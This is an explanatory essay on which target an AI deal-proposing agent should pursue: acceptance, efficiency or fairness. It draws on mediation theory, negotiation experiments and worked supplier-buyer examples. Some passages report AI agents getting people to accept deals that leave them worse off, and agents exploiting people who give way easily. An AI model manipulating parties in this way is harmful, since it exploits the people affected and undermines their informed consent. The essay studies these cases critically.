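# Should an AI agent that proposes deals aim for acceptance, efficiency or fairness?

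## What a proposal-generating agent does and how a deal is judged

A proposal-generating agent is an AI system that drafts complete agreements for two or more parties, who remain free to refuse them. It might suggest delivery terms to a manufacturer and its supplier, or a settlement to a shop and a customer arguing over a refund. Human mediators have long relied on judgement and experience to make such suggestions, but a program needs an explicit rule for choosing among possible drafts. The rule could select the deal both sides are most likely to accept, one that leaves no joint gain unused, or one that divides the gains fairly, and these are not always the same deal.

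In *Automated Negotiations*, a review from around 2008 of programs that bargain with people, Lin and Kraus asked what makes a good negotiating agent. Their possible answers included the highest payoff for the agent itself, the highest combined payoff for both negotiators, and the largest share of talks that end in agreement, but not fairness. They declined to choose among these answers and did not claim that a best one exists.

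### From preferences to a yes or a no

The agent first has to find out what each party wants, and the simplest way is to ask. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) staged a quarrel over an online purchase, with people as sellers and an AI system as the buyer. Each seller spread 100 points over four issues (a refund, the buyer's bad review, the seller's bad review, apologies), and the mediator could see the numbers. Such answers change over time. When the sellers restated their preferences after the quarrel, the new rankings correlated only moderately with the old ones, at 0.58. If nobody supplies numbers, the agent has to infer preferences from what people say. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a language-model system that does this by talking to people before a mediation starts. Its estimates of their preferences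 had a root-mean-square error (roughly, the typical size of a miss) of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for human mediators, though the study tested only one scenario.

The agent then generates candidate deals. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) gives each issue a short menu of options and defines a complete deal as one option from each menu. Ten issues with four options each allow more than a million deals, so the agent has to search for promising combinations instead of listing them all.

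To compare candidates, the agent gives each one a score for each party. Hale and Gratch use a weighted sum:

value of a deal to a party = sum over all issues of (weight of the issue to that party × level achieved on it)

The level runs from 0, the party's worst outcome on that issue, to 1, its best. Adding the issues up assumes that they do not interact, so early payment is worth the same to a supplier regardless of the delivery date. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but the assumption can fail in real contracts. For example, a supplier with an early delivery date who must buy materials in a hurry needs the cash more.

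The score may also include the probability of acceptance. An acceptance model is a learned predictor of the probability that a given party will accept a given proposal. Lin and Kraus describe an early and rather crude program of a similar kind, which Katz and Kraus built for the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can only accept or reject the proposal. If someone had accepted an offer, the program counted every more generous offer as acceptable too, and if someone had rejected an offer, it counted every less generous one as a failure, with some tolerance for exceptions. An acceptance-maximizing agent picks the proposal with the highest predicted probability that all parties will accept.

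Finally, the agent proposes one draft and the parties answer. A rejection can be hard to interpret. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, the simulated counterpart accepts an offer only with some probability, so it may answer even a good offer with a counter-offer. It breaks off the talks only if the offer is worse than the least it would take. The agent can therefore infer from a walk-away that its offer fell short of that minimum, but it learns much less from a counter-offer.

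Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran nearly the whole procedure. Two language-model agents held different stocks of two goods, and each sought its own gain. A third copy of the same model, instructed to maximize the total gain, proposed a trade, which went through only if both agents privately accepted it. When the proposer knew exactly how much each side valued each good, it came close to the largest possible total. When it had only a ranking of the goods, or less, it did worse than the two agents haggling directly, because they could learn about each other as they talked, while the proposer had to work from what it knew at the start. The comparison changed the instructions and the form of communication as well as the information, so it cannot isolate a single cause, but a proposer that gets one attempt still depends heavily on what it knows about the parties.

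### Neutral proposers and one-sided negotiators

According to MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table*, Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt University sort the uses of AI in negotiation by whether the system sits in front of a party, beside it, behind it, or between the parties. A proposal-generating agent sits between the parties. A system in front of one party is a one-sided negotiator, which makes and answers offers for a principal, the person or firm it represents. Its deals are judged by how good they are for the principal.

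Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that each represented one person in a real market. The company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. A separate Claude agent for each employee then posted listings and haggled, and together the agents closed 186 deals. The employees did not approve deals before they were final, so they had in effect given up their right to refuse. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one got $38 for the same seller from the same buyer. Participants still rated the two models' deals as equally fair, which suggests that asking the people affected may not be a reliable way to judge a division.

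An agent that negotiates for one side can work in almost the same way as one that proposes deals for both. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-sided negotiator that infers its partner's preferences, computes candidate offers, estimates how likely the partner is to accept each one, and sends the offer that best combines that estimate with its own tactics. It uses the estimate only to improve its own score. In simulated talks over campsite supplies, the agent averaged 21.2 points and its partner 13.0. Without the component that optimizes offers, the averages were 20.1 and 16.4. Optimizing therefore raised the agent's score by about one point and lowered its partner's by more than three, partly because 16% of talks ended in a walk-away, compared with 4% without it. That may count as success for a one-sided negotiator, but not for a proposer that serves both parties, because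 their combined score fell.

A neutral proposer can also use one side's private information without revealing it to the other. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs to know the higher figure, but the seller's agent would exploit it. A neutral proposer can use that figure to find a workable price.

A neutral agent can't take sides, but neutrality doesn't determine which of many drafts that look even-handed it should send. Hale and Gratch's AI mediators were instructed to stay "neutral" and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement", but the parties proposed the final terms themselves. An agent that writes the terms has to make that choice itself, so it needs a target.

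### A supplier and a buyer

A small example illustrates the targets. A supplier and a buyer must settle two issues, the payment date and the delivery date. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. Getting its preferred payment date is worth 80 to the supplier and 20 to the buyer. Getting its preferred delivery date is worth 20 to the supplier and 80 to the buyer. Either side may also pay the other money as part of the deal, which economists call a side payment.

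| Deal | Supplier | Buyer | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both issues split midway | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Supplier gets its way on both | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Each wins the issue it values less | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Each wins the issue it values more | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Each wins the issue it values more, and the buyer pays the supplier 45 | 125 | 35 | 160 |

Joint value is the sum of what a deal is worth to the parties, measured in money. Let x be the share of the payment issue that goes the supplier's way, from 0 to 1, and y the same share of the delivery issue. Before any side payment, the supplier gets 80x + 20y and the buyer gets 20(1 − x) + 80(1 − y). These add up to 100 + 60x − 60y, which reaches its maximum of 160 when x is 1 and y is 0. In that deal, the supplier decides the payment date and the buyer decides the delivery date. A side payment doesn't change the joint value because it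 only moves money from one party to the other.

Moving from the midway split to that deal is an integrative trade, in which each side concedes what it values less and gains what it values more, so both end up better off. Here each side gains 30. Hale and Gratch measure the room for such trades as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two parties' lists of weights. The measure is 0 when both parties care about the issues in the same proportions and 1 when they care about entirely different ones. With the supplier's weights at 80 and 20 and the buyer's at 20 and 80, the measure is about 0.53.

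People can miss the trade because of fixed-pie bias, the mistaken belief that whatever one side gains in a negotiation the other must lose. A buyer with this belief thinks a supplier who presses for early payment is just asking for a bigger share of 100, and sees a midway split as the sensible compromise.

A deal is Pareto-efficient when no other feasible deal is better for one party and no worse for the other. Side payments make this test easy to apply. Any deal with a joint value below 160 fails it, because the parties could switch to the terms worth 160 and share the gain. The deal that gives the supplier everything it wants, worth 100 to the supplier and 0 to the buyer, is therefore inefficient, even though nothing more is left to concede to the supplier. If the supplier gave way on delivery and collected 40 from the buyer in return, it would end up with 120 and the buyer with 40.

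### What each side has without a deal

Whether the supplier and the buyer should take any of these deals depends on their outside options. An outside option is what a party can actually get if it walks away from the negotiation, for instance by selling to another customer. (Negotiation textbooks use the term BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement.) In the equal case, both outside options are worth 30. In the unequal case, the supplier's is worth 60 and the buyer's 20. Surplus is what a deal gives a party beyond its outside option. If each party gets 80, each has a surplus of 50 in the equal case, while in the unequal case the supplier's surplus is 20 and the buyer's is 60. The midway split is acceptable to both parties only in the equal case, because a supplier that can get 60 elsewhere has no reason to take 50.

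A party's reservation value is the value of the worst deal it would accept. For a well-informed, rational party, this equals the value of its outside option, but people are not always well informed or rational. If the supplier in the equal case believes that another customer would give it 55, when the true figure is 30, it will refuse the midway split at 50 and lose 20. A buyer who wrongly thinks it has no alternative may accept a deal worth 10 and give up the 30 it could have had elsewhere. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* uses one number both for what a party receives without a deal and for the minimum it will accept. This is harmless in a simulation where every agent knows its alternatives. An acceptance model trained on real answers, however, learns reservation values that include people's mistakes about their alternatives.

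The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs from which a bargaining solution measures each side's gain. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one deal from the feasible set (all the deals open to the parties), given the disagreement point. The best known is the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains. Whoever applies the rule must choose the disagreement point, and the outside options are only one candidate. Hale and Gratch, for example, score a walk-away as zero for both sides.

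Economists have often, without much thought, assumed that bargainers start from their outside options and split what remains. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue in *An outside option experiment* that this misdescribes how people bargain. Based on a strategic analysis, they predict that an outside option affects the deal only if the party would really leave to take it. Suppose the supplier and the buyer would otherwise divide the 160 evenly. Raising the supplier's outside option from 30 to 60 should then change nothing, because the supplier would still rather have 80 than 60. The conventional method would instead start from 60 and 20 and split the remaining 80 evenly, giving the supplier 100 and the buyer 60. In their experiment, Binmore and colleagues found that their prediction performed well against the conventional method. This result concerns what bargainers do and does not settle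 what a neutral proposer ought to suggest.

A disagreement point can be set by what the parties are entitled to, for example by law, even if they could not really get it. This is called a normative baseline. If a statute guaranteed the buyer terms worth 40, its normative baseline would be 40, even if its best offer elsewhere was still worth 20.

### Three targets, three verdicts on the same deal

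An agent that aims at acceptance proposes the draft that all parties are most likely to accept. An agent that aims at efficiency proposes a draft for which no feasible alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. An agent that aims at fairness proposes a draft that divides the gains by some standard of justice, such as giving each side an equal surplus.

In the equal case, if both sides know their outside options, both have good reason to accept the midway split, because it gives each of them 50 and walking away would give each 30. The split is also fair, if fairness means equal surplus, but it is inefficient because it leaves 60 of joint value unused.

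An efficient deal is not necessarily fair or acceptable to both sides. If each side wins the issue it values more and the buyer also pays the supplier 45, the supplier ends up with 125 and the buyer with 35. This deal is efficient, but the buyer gains 5 over having no deal while the supplier gains 95, and few people would call that fair. If the payment rises to 60, the deal is still efficient, but the buyer is left with 20 and would do better to walk away.

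Real buyers might well refuse the 35 too. If the division offends them, people turn down offers that would leave them better off. Who makes the offer also seems to matter. Lin and Kraus cite an ultimatum-game experiment in which people rejected unfair offers significantly more often when they came from other humans than from a computer. If that carries over to contracts, an AI proposer could get people to accept lopsided terms that they would refuse from a human.

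A change that helps AI negotiators reach more agreements can also make those agreements less balanced. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents haggle over the price of a single good. Any price that suits both sides creates the same total gain, so the price only determines how they divide it. In four-message talks between two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the agents reached agreement 70% of the time when they knew only whether a mutually profitable price existed, and 93.3% of the time when they knew each other's exact figures. But on a scale where an even split scores 1, the average balance of the agreements fell from 0.84, the score of a 70-to-30 split, to 0.24, about the score of a 94-to-6 split.

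When the outside options are unequal, it is no longer obvious which deal is fair. If the supplier and the buyer each get 80, the buyer gains three times as much as the supplier compared with walking away. If the supplier gets 100 and the buyer 60, each gains 40, but the supplier ends up with far more. Both deals are efficient, and both leave each side better off than no deal. Choosing between them requires deciding whether the supplier's better alternative entitles it to a better deal.

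## The case for proposing what both sides will accept

An agent that aims at acceptance leaves the judgement of a deal to the people who will be bound by it. The supplier knows whether early payment would save it from insolvency or just tidy up its accounts, while an outsider sees only that the supplier gave early payment a weight of 80. On this view, a deal's legitimacy also comes from consent. The parties owe each other performance because they agreed to the terms, whatever a third person thinks of them. And if one side refuses a draft, neither side gets any of the joint value it would have created.

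Mediators were making these arguments long before anyone wrote a program to draft agreements.

### The mediator without a preferred outcome

In 1981 Lawrence Susskind proposed that mediators of environmental disputes should take responsibility for the quality of the settlements they help to reach. Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that someone who does this is no longer a mediator. He defined mediation as a voluntary procedure in which a neutral person helps the parties find solutions they can accept. Police officers, parents and regulators also settle disputes, often by pressuring people. Stulberg did not think they do this badly, but he thought they offer a different service and that the parties should know which one they are getting.

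Part of Stulberg's argument is that parties will tell a neutral mediator their priorities, acceptable trade-offs and internal disagreements because the mediator isn't pushing for a particular outcome. If a mediator knows that a party is making a demand only to satisfy one of its factions, he can urge the party in front of everyone to drop it, which lets the party do so without losing face. If the mediator favors an outcome, each party has to weigh what to reveal, as it does with its opponent. Stulberg's example was a congressman who mediated a dispute over a water treatment project after publicly backing one side's position. The talks succeeded, but Stulberg suspected that the parties might not have told the congressman about every alternative they could accept. An AI proposer also needs the parties to be candid. In the experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, the proposer did worse than direct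 haggling when it knew little about what each side valued.

The other part concerns authority. Susskind wanted mediators to worry about joint gains that the parties had failed to use. Stulberg answered that a mediator who had to guarantee a Pareto-efficient outcome would need to consider every possible technical solution, learn the preferences of everyone affected and compare each solution with the status quo. He doubted that this was possible even in principle. He also asked who had authorized the mediator to secure the best outcome, and compared the role to that of a philosopher-king. His practical objection has lost some force, since a program that knows the supplier's and the buyer's weights can find the terms worth 160 immediately, but his objection about authority applies however fast the program is.

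Stulberg's mediator takes an active part in the negotiation. In one of his examples, an employer wants a longer working week. The union wants five more vacation days for everyone and the day after Thanksgiving off, with that day's hours made up at another time. The mediator meets the union alone, warns it that the employer will concede little on vacation because it is trying to get time back, and suggests concentrating on the day after Thanksgiving. He then tells the employer that it would lose no working time by granting this request, and that the day's seven hours of work might be more productive on another date. He never calls either side's demand fair or unfair. He estimates what each will agree to and steers them toward it, which is roughly what an acceptance model would let a program do. Here the estimate also leads to an integrative trade, because the union gets a day it values and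 the employer gives up little.

A neutral mediator can also leave room for terms that no general rule would produce. *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (Stulberg, 2012) describes a tenant who stops paying rent because the landlord painted the walls white instead of dark blue. In most US jurisdictions, this doesn't excuse the missed rent. A mediator who insists for that reason that the tenant pay is impartial, since she would tell any tenant the same, but she isn't neutral, because she has already decided the outcome. She may never discover a deal that both sides would prefer, in which the tenant paints the apartment blue, the landlord forgives the missed rent, and the landlord may repaint at the tenant's expense six months before the lease ends.

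Stulberg's argument less clearly supports an agent that writes the whole agreement. In the same article he imagines a business card that reads "Have solution; what's your problem?" and advises against hiring its owner as a mediator, though she might make a good consultant. An AI system that delivers a finished draft looks rather like the consultant. The parties can still refuse the draft, but whoever writes it decides which of many acceptable deals they consider first.

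Professional rules in the United States also put the parties' choice at the center. *The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), approved by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, require mediators to respect party self-determination, defined as a "voluntary, uncoerced decision" in which each party makes free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them. They require impartiality but don't mention neutrality, an omission Stulberg regrets. *Neutrality in 2020*, a later reply to his 1981 article, calls that article foundational but questions whether practitioners still understand neutrality as he intended.

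Under the Model Standards, a mediator may not undermine the parties' self-determination for the sake of a higher settlement rate. A company that rewards its agent for every signed deal gives it a reason to do that. Self-determination is a good argument for letting the parties decide, but it doesn't show that more signed deals are always better.

### Agents that learn what people accept

A human mediator uses experience to estimate what people will accept. In *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010) trained a program to estimate this from data. They used Colored Trails, a game where two players try to reach a goal on a board of colored squares. To enter a square, a player must hand in a chip of the same color, and at least one player starts without the chips needed to reach the goal. One player proposes a swap and the other accepts or refuses. After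 a refusal, both keep the chips they started with, so everyone can calculate each player's outside option exactly.

The acceptance model used four numbers to describe an offer from the responder's side. The supplier and the buyer can stand in for the two players. In the unequal case, with outside options of 60 and 20, suppose the supplier makes the offer and the buyer responds:

| Input to the model | Each gets 80 | Supplier gets 100, buyer gets 60 |
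|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain over no deal | 60 | 40 |
| Combined gain of both sides | 80 | 80 |
| Buyer's total minus supplier's total | 0 | −40 |
| Buyer's gain minus supplier's gain | 40 | 0 |

The last two rows express different ideas of equality, one based on totals and the other on gains.

The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score u, and converts the score into a probability:

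probability of a yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. The curve allows for mistakes, since people sometimes refuse offers they would normally like, especially when the decision is close.

Gal and colleagues fitted the weights to 192 games played by 32 people, assuming that responders come in types with different weights. Since nobody can observe a person's type, the program estimated from each answer how likely the responder was to belong to each type, and adjusted the weights of the likelier types more. The version they chose to test had two types. Both put the most weight on the combined gain and somewhat less on their own. In judging inequality, the first type, with a probability of 0.36, cared mainly about totals, and the second, with a probability of 0.63, about gains. Both ideas of equality seem to have influenced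 what people accepted, though 192 games is a small basis for sorting people into types.

The agent did not simply send the offer with the best chance of a yes. It maximized its own expected score:

expected score = probability of a yes × own score with the deal + probability of a no × own score without it

This difference can change which deal the agent proposes. Suppose that in the equal case, a model predicts a 99% chance that the buyer accepts an even offer of 80 each, and a 65% chance that the buyer accepts a lopsided offer of 35 for the buyer and 125 for the supplier. With an outside option of 30, the supplier can expect 79.5 from the even offer and 91.75 from the lopsided one, so an agent working for the supplier would send the lopsided offer. An acceptance-maximizing agent would use the same predictions for the buyer, add predictions for the supplier, and send the even offer as long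 as the supplier was also likely to accept it.

Ten new people took part in the test, which ran for 21 rounds. In every round, three computer agents and one person each made an offer to a human responder in the same game. One agent used the learned model. Another followed the Nash equilibrium, which here means asking for as much as possible while leaving the responder slightly better off than with no deal. The third used the Nash bargaining solution.

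| Proposer | Total score | Accepted | Declined | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |

The equilibrium agent did worst because people turned down offers that would have left them better off. In one game, no deal would have left the proposer with 75 points and the responder with 150. The equilibrium agent proposed 180 for itself and 160 for the responder, who refused. The learning agent proposed 170 for each, which the responder accepted.

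The human proposers did better on acceptance than the learning agent. Responders accepted 16 of the 17 offers people made and 16 of the agent's 21. The agent scored more points because it made an offer in every round and earned more from the trades that went through. Its lead was significant at the 5% level over the two other programs, but only at the 10% level over people.

People also sometimes accepted deals from the learned model that left them worse off. In one game, the responder had 170 points without a deal and the agent had 45. The agent proposed a swap that would leave the responder with 150 and itself with 70, and the responder accepted. The agent proposed four deals like this and all were accepted, even though its training data contained only one such case. People are free to be generous, but these responders did not know whether a person or a program was asking, and an agent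 that learns who gives way easily can keep asking the same people. Acceptance therefore doesn't prove that a deal leaves someone better off, even when that person can see all the numbers.

Predictions from one setting may not hold in another. In a separate experiment with 32 people, Gal and colleagues presented the same choices either as the board game or as a bare table of payoffs. Proposers offered the other player an average gain of 47.6 points in the game but 36 in the table. Since even a change of format can affect offers this much, a model trained on a game may be a poor guide for an agent that drafts supply contracts.

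The parties may also break a deal after signing it. In another version of the game, players could promise chips and then not send them. One agent built for this version tracked how helpful and how reliable its partner had been, and adjusted both its offers and its own deliveries. When each player needed the other's chips, the agent averaged 163 points against people, while people playing each other averaged 131. Across all games the averages were 143 and 136, too close to count as a real difference. An agent that aims for deals that last would have to predict whether the parties will keep a deal as well as whether they will accept it.

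### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described a later and much better-known system, the Habermas Machine, in *Science*, in 2024. It looks for statements that people with different political views can endorse. In the experiments, members of groups of up to five people each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then worked in steps:

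1. A language model wrote a batch of candidate group statements from the opinions.
2. A reward model (a model that assigns scores to texts) predicted how strongly each member would endorse each candidate, given what that member had written.
3. The system turned the predictions into a ranking for each member and ran a simulated election among the candidates. It used the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. A statement that would beat every other one head to head always wins.
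4. The members ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote critiques of the winner.
5. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, and the members ranked these as well. Finally they chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The procedure took about 15 minutes per question. The researchers trained the system on data from 2,110 people in the UK recruited online, and repeated the main findings with a demographically representative UK sample. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of people acting as mediators, and the machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. The round of critiques raised endorsement further, and groups were less divided after the process than before. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to its success.

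The first group statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, minority views got more than proportional weight. So many people can endorse a group statement that doesn't just repeat what most of them already thought.

The reward model was a version of Chinchilla, a language model that was already small and dated in 2024. It still predicted endorsements better than a much larger general-purpose model, because the researchers had trained it on people's preferences in this task. Anyone who wants to predict acceptance therefore has reason to collect people's answers instead of relying on a newer model's general knowledge.

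The election is harder to apply to a contract between two parties, because with two voters one draft beats another only if both prefer it. If the supplier prefers the first draft and the buyer the second, the vote is a tie. The election could therefore rule out drafts that both sides like less than some alternative, but it couldn't choose among the rest. In a larger group, a statement can win even though one member would never sign it, which is a problem for a contract because everyone has to agree to it.

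People also lose very little by endorsing a statement. The supplier and the buyer could both endorse a sentence about the importance of prompt payment and reliable delivery, but agreeing to the buyer's payment date costs the supplier 80. People may be much more careful about terms that cost them money. Vague wording that helps a statement win approval is also a defect in a contract. Blandness could become a problem even for statements if a system tries to please thousands of people at once.

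Money also gives people a reason to mislead the system. The Habermas Machine relies on participants writing what they really think. A supplier that knows the agent aims for acceptance has an incentive to seem hard to please, because the agent may then offer it better terms.

### Uninformed and forced consent

The case for acceptance depends on consent being informed and free, and sometimes it isn't. Stulberg himself gives the examples of a tenant who settles for the return of her deposit without knowing that the law entitles her to three times the amount, and a divorcing spouse who accepts less support than the law prescribes. Others agree because they have no real choice. A supplier that can't pay its workers next week may sign almost anything, even if it knows all the facts. An acceptance model trained on such people would correctly predict that they will say yes. Presenting a deal persuasively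 can also get a yes without improving the terms.

Defenders of consent can reply that a yes counts only if the process behind it was sound. Stulberg relies here on a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses first, we already know that equal slices are fair, and the procedure is a way to get them. In what Rawls calls pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard of a fair result, and a result is fair because a fair procedure led to it. Stulberg argues that mediation can work like this if it meets six conditions:

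- Each party is able to make its own decisions.
- Nobody permanently gives up a fundamental freedom, for example by promising lifelong service in return for food and shelter.
- The parties could make the outcome public, which rules out deals that work only because everyone else obeys the rules.
- The people affected can take part and can raise what matters to them.
- The parties have some way of getting adequate information.
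- People with deeply opposed values can take part without first changing their views.

Stulberg holds that if a mediation meets all six and the mediator is neutral, any outcome the parties accept is just, even if it breaks some outside standard, such as the usual level of support after a divorce.

This is a good reply to the problem of ignorance. The tenant who doesn't know about her right to triple damages lacks adequate information, so her consent doesn't yet settle the matter. But somebody has to make sure she gets that information. According to the Model Standards, a mediator can't personally guarantee that every choice is free and informed, but should, where appropriate, tell the parties how important it is to consult other professionals. An AI agent could do at least that before it asks for a signature. It might also ask each party what they expect to get without a deal, and suggest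 checking any figure that looks wrong.

Some agreements are objectionable even when everyone understands them. In 1981 Stulberg considered a union and an employer that agree on racially discriminatory hiring. He thought the mediator should press them hard on whether the agreement is legal, whether they would accept it as a rule for everyone, whether the authorities will overturn it, and whether it is in their own interest. If they persist, he thought the mediator may withdraw, as a moral agent and not in his role as mediator. An AI agent could likewise refuse to draft such a contract, even if it had no general theory of fair prices.

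The reply is much weaker when one side consents out of desperate need. Stulberg's first condition requires only that a party be able to choose between at least two actions, and a desperate supplier can choose to sign or go bankrupt. The ban on giving up fundamental freedoms would stop the supplier from selling itself into servitude, but not from accepting a terrible price. Stulberg acknowledges that a more powerful party may refuse to discuss what the weaker one wants to raise, but regards this as a practical challenge, not a question of justice. Someone who thinks a fair deal shouldn't depend on which side would lose less by walking away will not accept that answer.

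## The case for proposing an efficient deal

When the supplier and the buyer both accept the midway split, each shows only that it prefers 50 to the 30 it could get elsewhere. They haven't compared the split with better deals, because nobody proposed any. An agent that knows their weights also knows of a deal that gives each of them 80. If it proposes the midway split anyway, it can't justify the choice to either side, since each gets 30 less than it could have.

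Like the argument for acceptance, this argument relies on the parties' own ranking of the deals. It avoids part of Stulberg's objection about authority, because replacing a deal worth 50 to each side with one worth 80 to each doesn't impose an outsider's view of what the parties ought to want. The agent only has to avoid proposing a deal when it knows of another that both sides would prefer. It doesn't have to guarantee the best possible outcome, which Stulberg thought no mediator could do.

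Howard Raiffa, a Harvard professor of managerial economics who helped found the field of negotiation analysis, wrote in 1982 that people in a dispute often fail to agree when some compromise would benefit all of them, and that many of the agreements they do reach are inefficient.

### Improving a deal after both sides have signed

Raiffa, in *Post-settlement settlements*, a column for *Negotiation Journal*, proposed a remedy. Weiss, in *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, describes the basic idea: before carrying out an agreement, the parties pause and ask each other whether they can improve it. A third party can also do the searching for them. In the equal case, this would work as follows:

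1. The supplier and the buyer sign the midway split, which is worth 50 to each.
2. Each tells the third party in confidence what the two issues are worth to it.
3. The third party looks for a deal that both prefer to the signed one. It proposes that the supplier decide the payment date and the buyer the delivery date, which gives each of them 80.
4. Either side may veto the proposal. If one does, the midway split stands, and if neither does, the new deal replaces it.

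The signed deal protects both sides during the second round. A veto now leaves each with 50, whereas a refusal in the original talks would have left each with 30. The supplier therefore takes less risk than before if it reveals how badly it needs early payment.

The supplier may still gain by lying. Suppose the third party uses side payments to split the reported gain evenly, and the supplier claims that the payment date is worth only 50 to it. On those figures, the new terms bring the supplier a gain of 15 and the buyer a gain of 30, so the third party has the buyer pay the supplier 7.5. The supplier really ends up with 87.5 and the buyer with 72.5. If the supplier claims a value below 20, the third party will conclude that the payment date matters more to the buyer, and will propose terms so bad for the supplier that it has to veto them.

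Many negotiators don't look for a better deal. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) gives preliminary results from 605 two-party negotiations. Only 20.8% of the negotiators who had reached an inefficient deal entered a post-settlement phase to try to improve it.

This need not be a mistake. In *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation*, Kersten and Mallory (1998) question the assumption that rational negotiators should accept every improvement suggested by an expert, a mediator or a computer. They do so partly because models of people's preferences simplify them. For example, the supplier's weights of 80 and 20 might leave out a promise to its staff about the delivery schedule, so a supplier that vetoes 80 and 80 may know something the third party doesn't. An agent that calls a deal "better for both" is relying on its own record of what each side wants.

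The improvement may also help one side more than the other. *Countering Negotiation Power Asymmetries by Using the Adjusted Winner Algorithm* (2023) reports a laboratory study of commercial negotiations between parties with unequal power. Applying a neutral algorithm after the talks clearly improved the overall results, but the more powerful party was likely to benefit most. The study attributes this to that party's lack of negotiating skill or effort, which its power hadn't made up for.

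### The Pareto Mediator

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) builds a similar idea into an algorithm that acts for people instead of sending them a draft. Each player in a game chooses an action and says whether the mediator may change it. The mediator works out what everyone would get from the chosen actions, then looks for the actions that give the delegating players the highest total without leaving any of them worse off than under the original choices. It can't change what the other players do.

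In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

| Choices | Payoffs without the mediator | Payoffs if both delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Without the mediator, both defect and get 1. If both choose to defect but also delegate, the mediator makes them both cooperate, and each gets 2. Like the signed deal in Raiffa's procedure, their original choices set the minimum each player can end up with.

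McAleer and colleagues prove that in a two-player game, delegating an action to a mediator never leaves a player worse off than taking the same action alone. They also find that when strategies don't involve chance, a stable outcome in which both players delegate has at least as high a total payoff as any stable outcome of the game without the mediator. An outcome is stable if neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. With more than two players, it can be better not to delegate. The mediator also protects only the players who delegate, so it may help them at the expense of someone who stayed out. A supplier and a buyer could similarly agree on terms that suit them both and harm a subcontractor.

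The experiments used learning programs as players and compared the Pareto Mediator with an older design, the Punishing Mediator. The Punishing Mediator picks the best joint outcome if everyone delegates, but otherwise uses the delegating players to hurt the rest. It could match the Pareto Mediator in random games with two players and two actions each, but it did worse as the number of players or actions grew. In Cleanup, a two-player video game, the players eat apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a river. The programs learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time, and both the average and the lowest rewards rose well above those in the original game. They never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator, because a program that delegated alone usually ended up in a fight that lowered its reward.

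Another experiment tested what happens when the mediator misjudges what people want. Simulated diners reserved tables at 300 restaurants, and the mediator estimated their tastes from Yelp ratings. When these estimates were correct, it did nearly as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a table. When diners' private tastes outweighed the tastes it could see, it still did better than having no mediator, and much better than the planner, which often sent diners to restaurants they didn't like. This is good evidence for letting people refuse. But the simulated diners played many rounds and could stop delegating after bad results, while a company signing a two-year contract doesn't have that chance. Wrong estimates can also break the mediator's promise that nobody will be worse off.

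### Choosing among efficient deals

If the buyer adds a payment of 30 to the terms worth 80 to each side, the supplier gets 110 and the buyer 50, and the deal is still efficient. Compared with the signed midway split, the supplier gets the entire gain of 60 and the buyer is no worse off. A Pareto Mediator that could use side payments would therefore have no basis for choosing between the two efficient deals. Any side payment of up to 50 in either direction leaves both parties at least as well off as walking away, so the efficient deals they could accept range from 130 for the supplier and 30 for the buyer to 30 for the supplier and 130 for the buyer. Efficiency doesn't determine how to divide the gain, so an agent needs another rule to pick one of these deals.

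Maximizing joint value is a stricter aim than Pareto efficiency. Suppose the parties can't make side payments. Giving the supplier its way on both issues is then Pareto-efficient, because any change would leave the supplier worse off, but the joint value of that deal is only 100. An agent that maximizes joint value would propose a deal worth 80 to each party, which takes 20 from the supplier to give the buyer 80. The supplier can reasonably ask why it should give up value for the buyer's gain. Side payments remove this conflict, because the buyer can compensate the supplier and still be better off.

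Adding up values also requires a common unit. Suppose the agent has only satisfaction scores and records the supplier's on a scale ten times as long as the buyer's. The supplier's weights become 800 and 200, while the buyer's stay at 20 and 80. The highest total now comes from giving the supplier what it wants on both issues, even though neither party's preferences have changed. The Pareto test doesn't have this problem because it compares each party's score only with that party's other scores.

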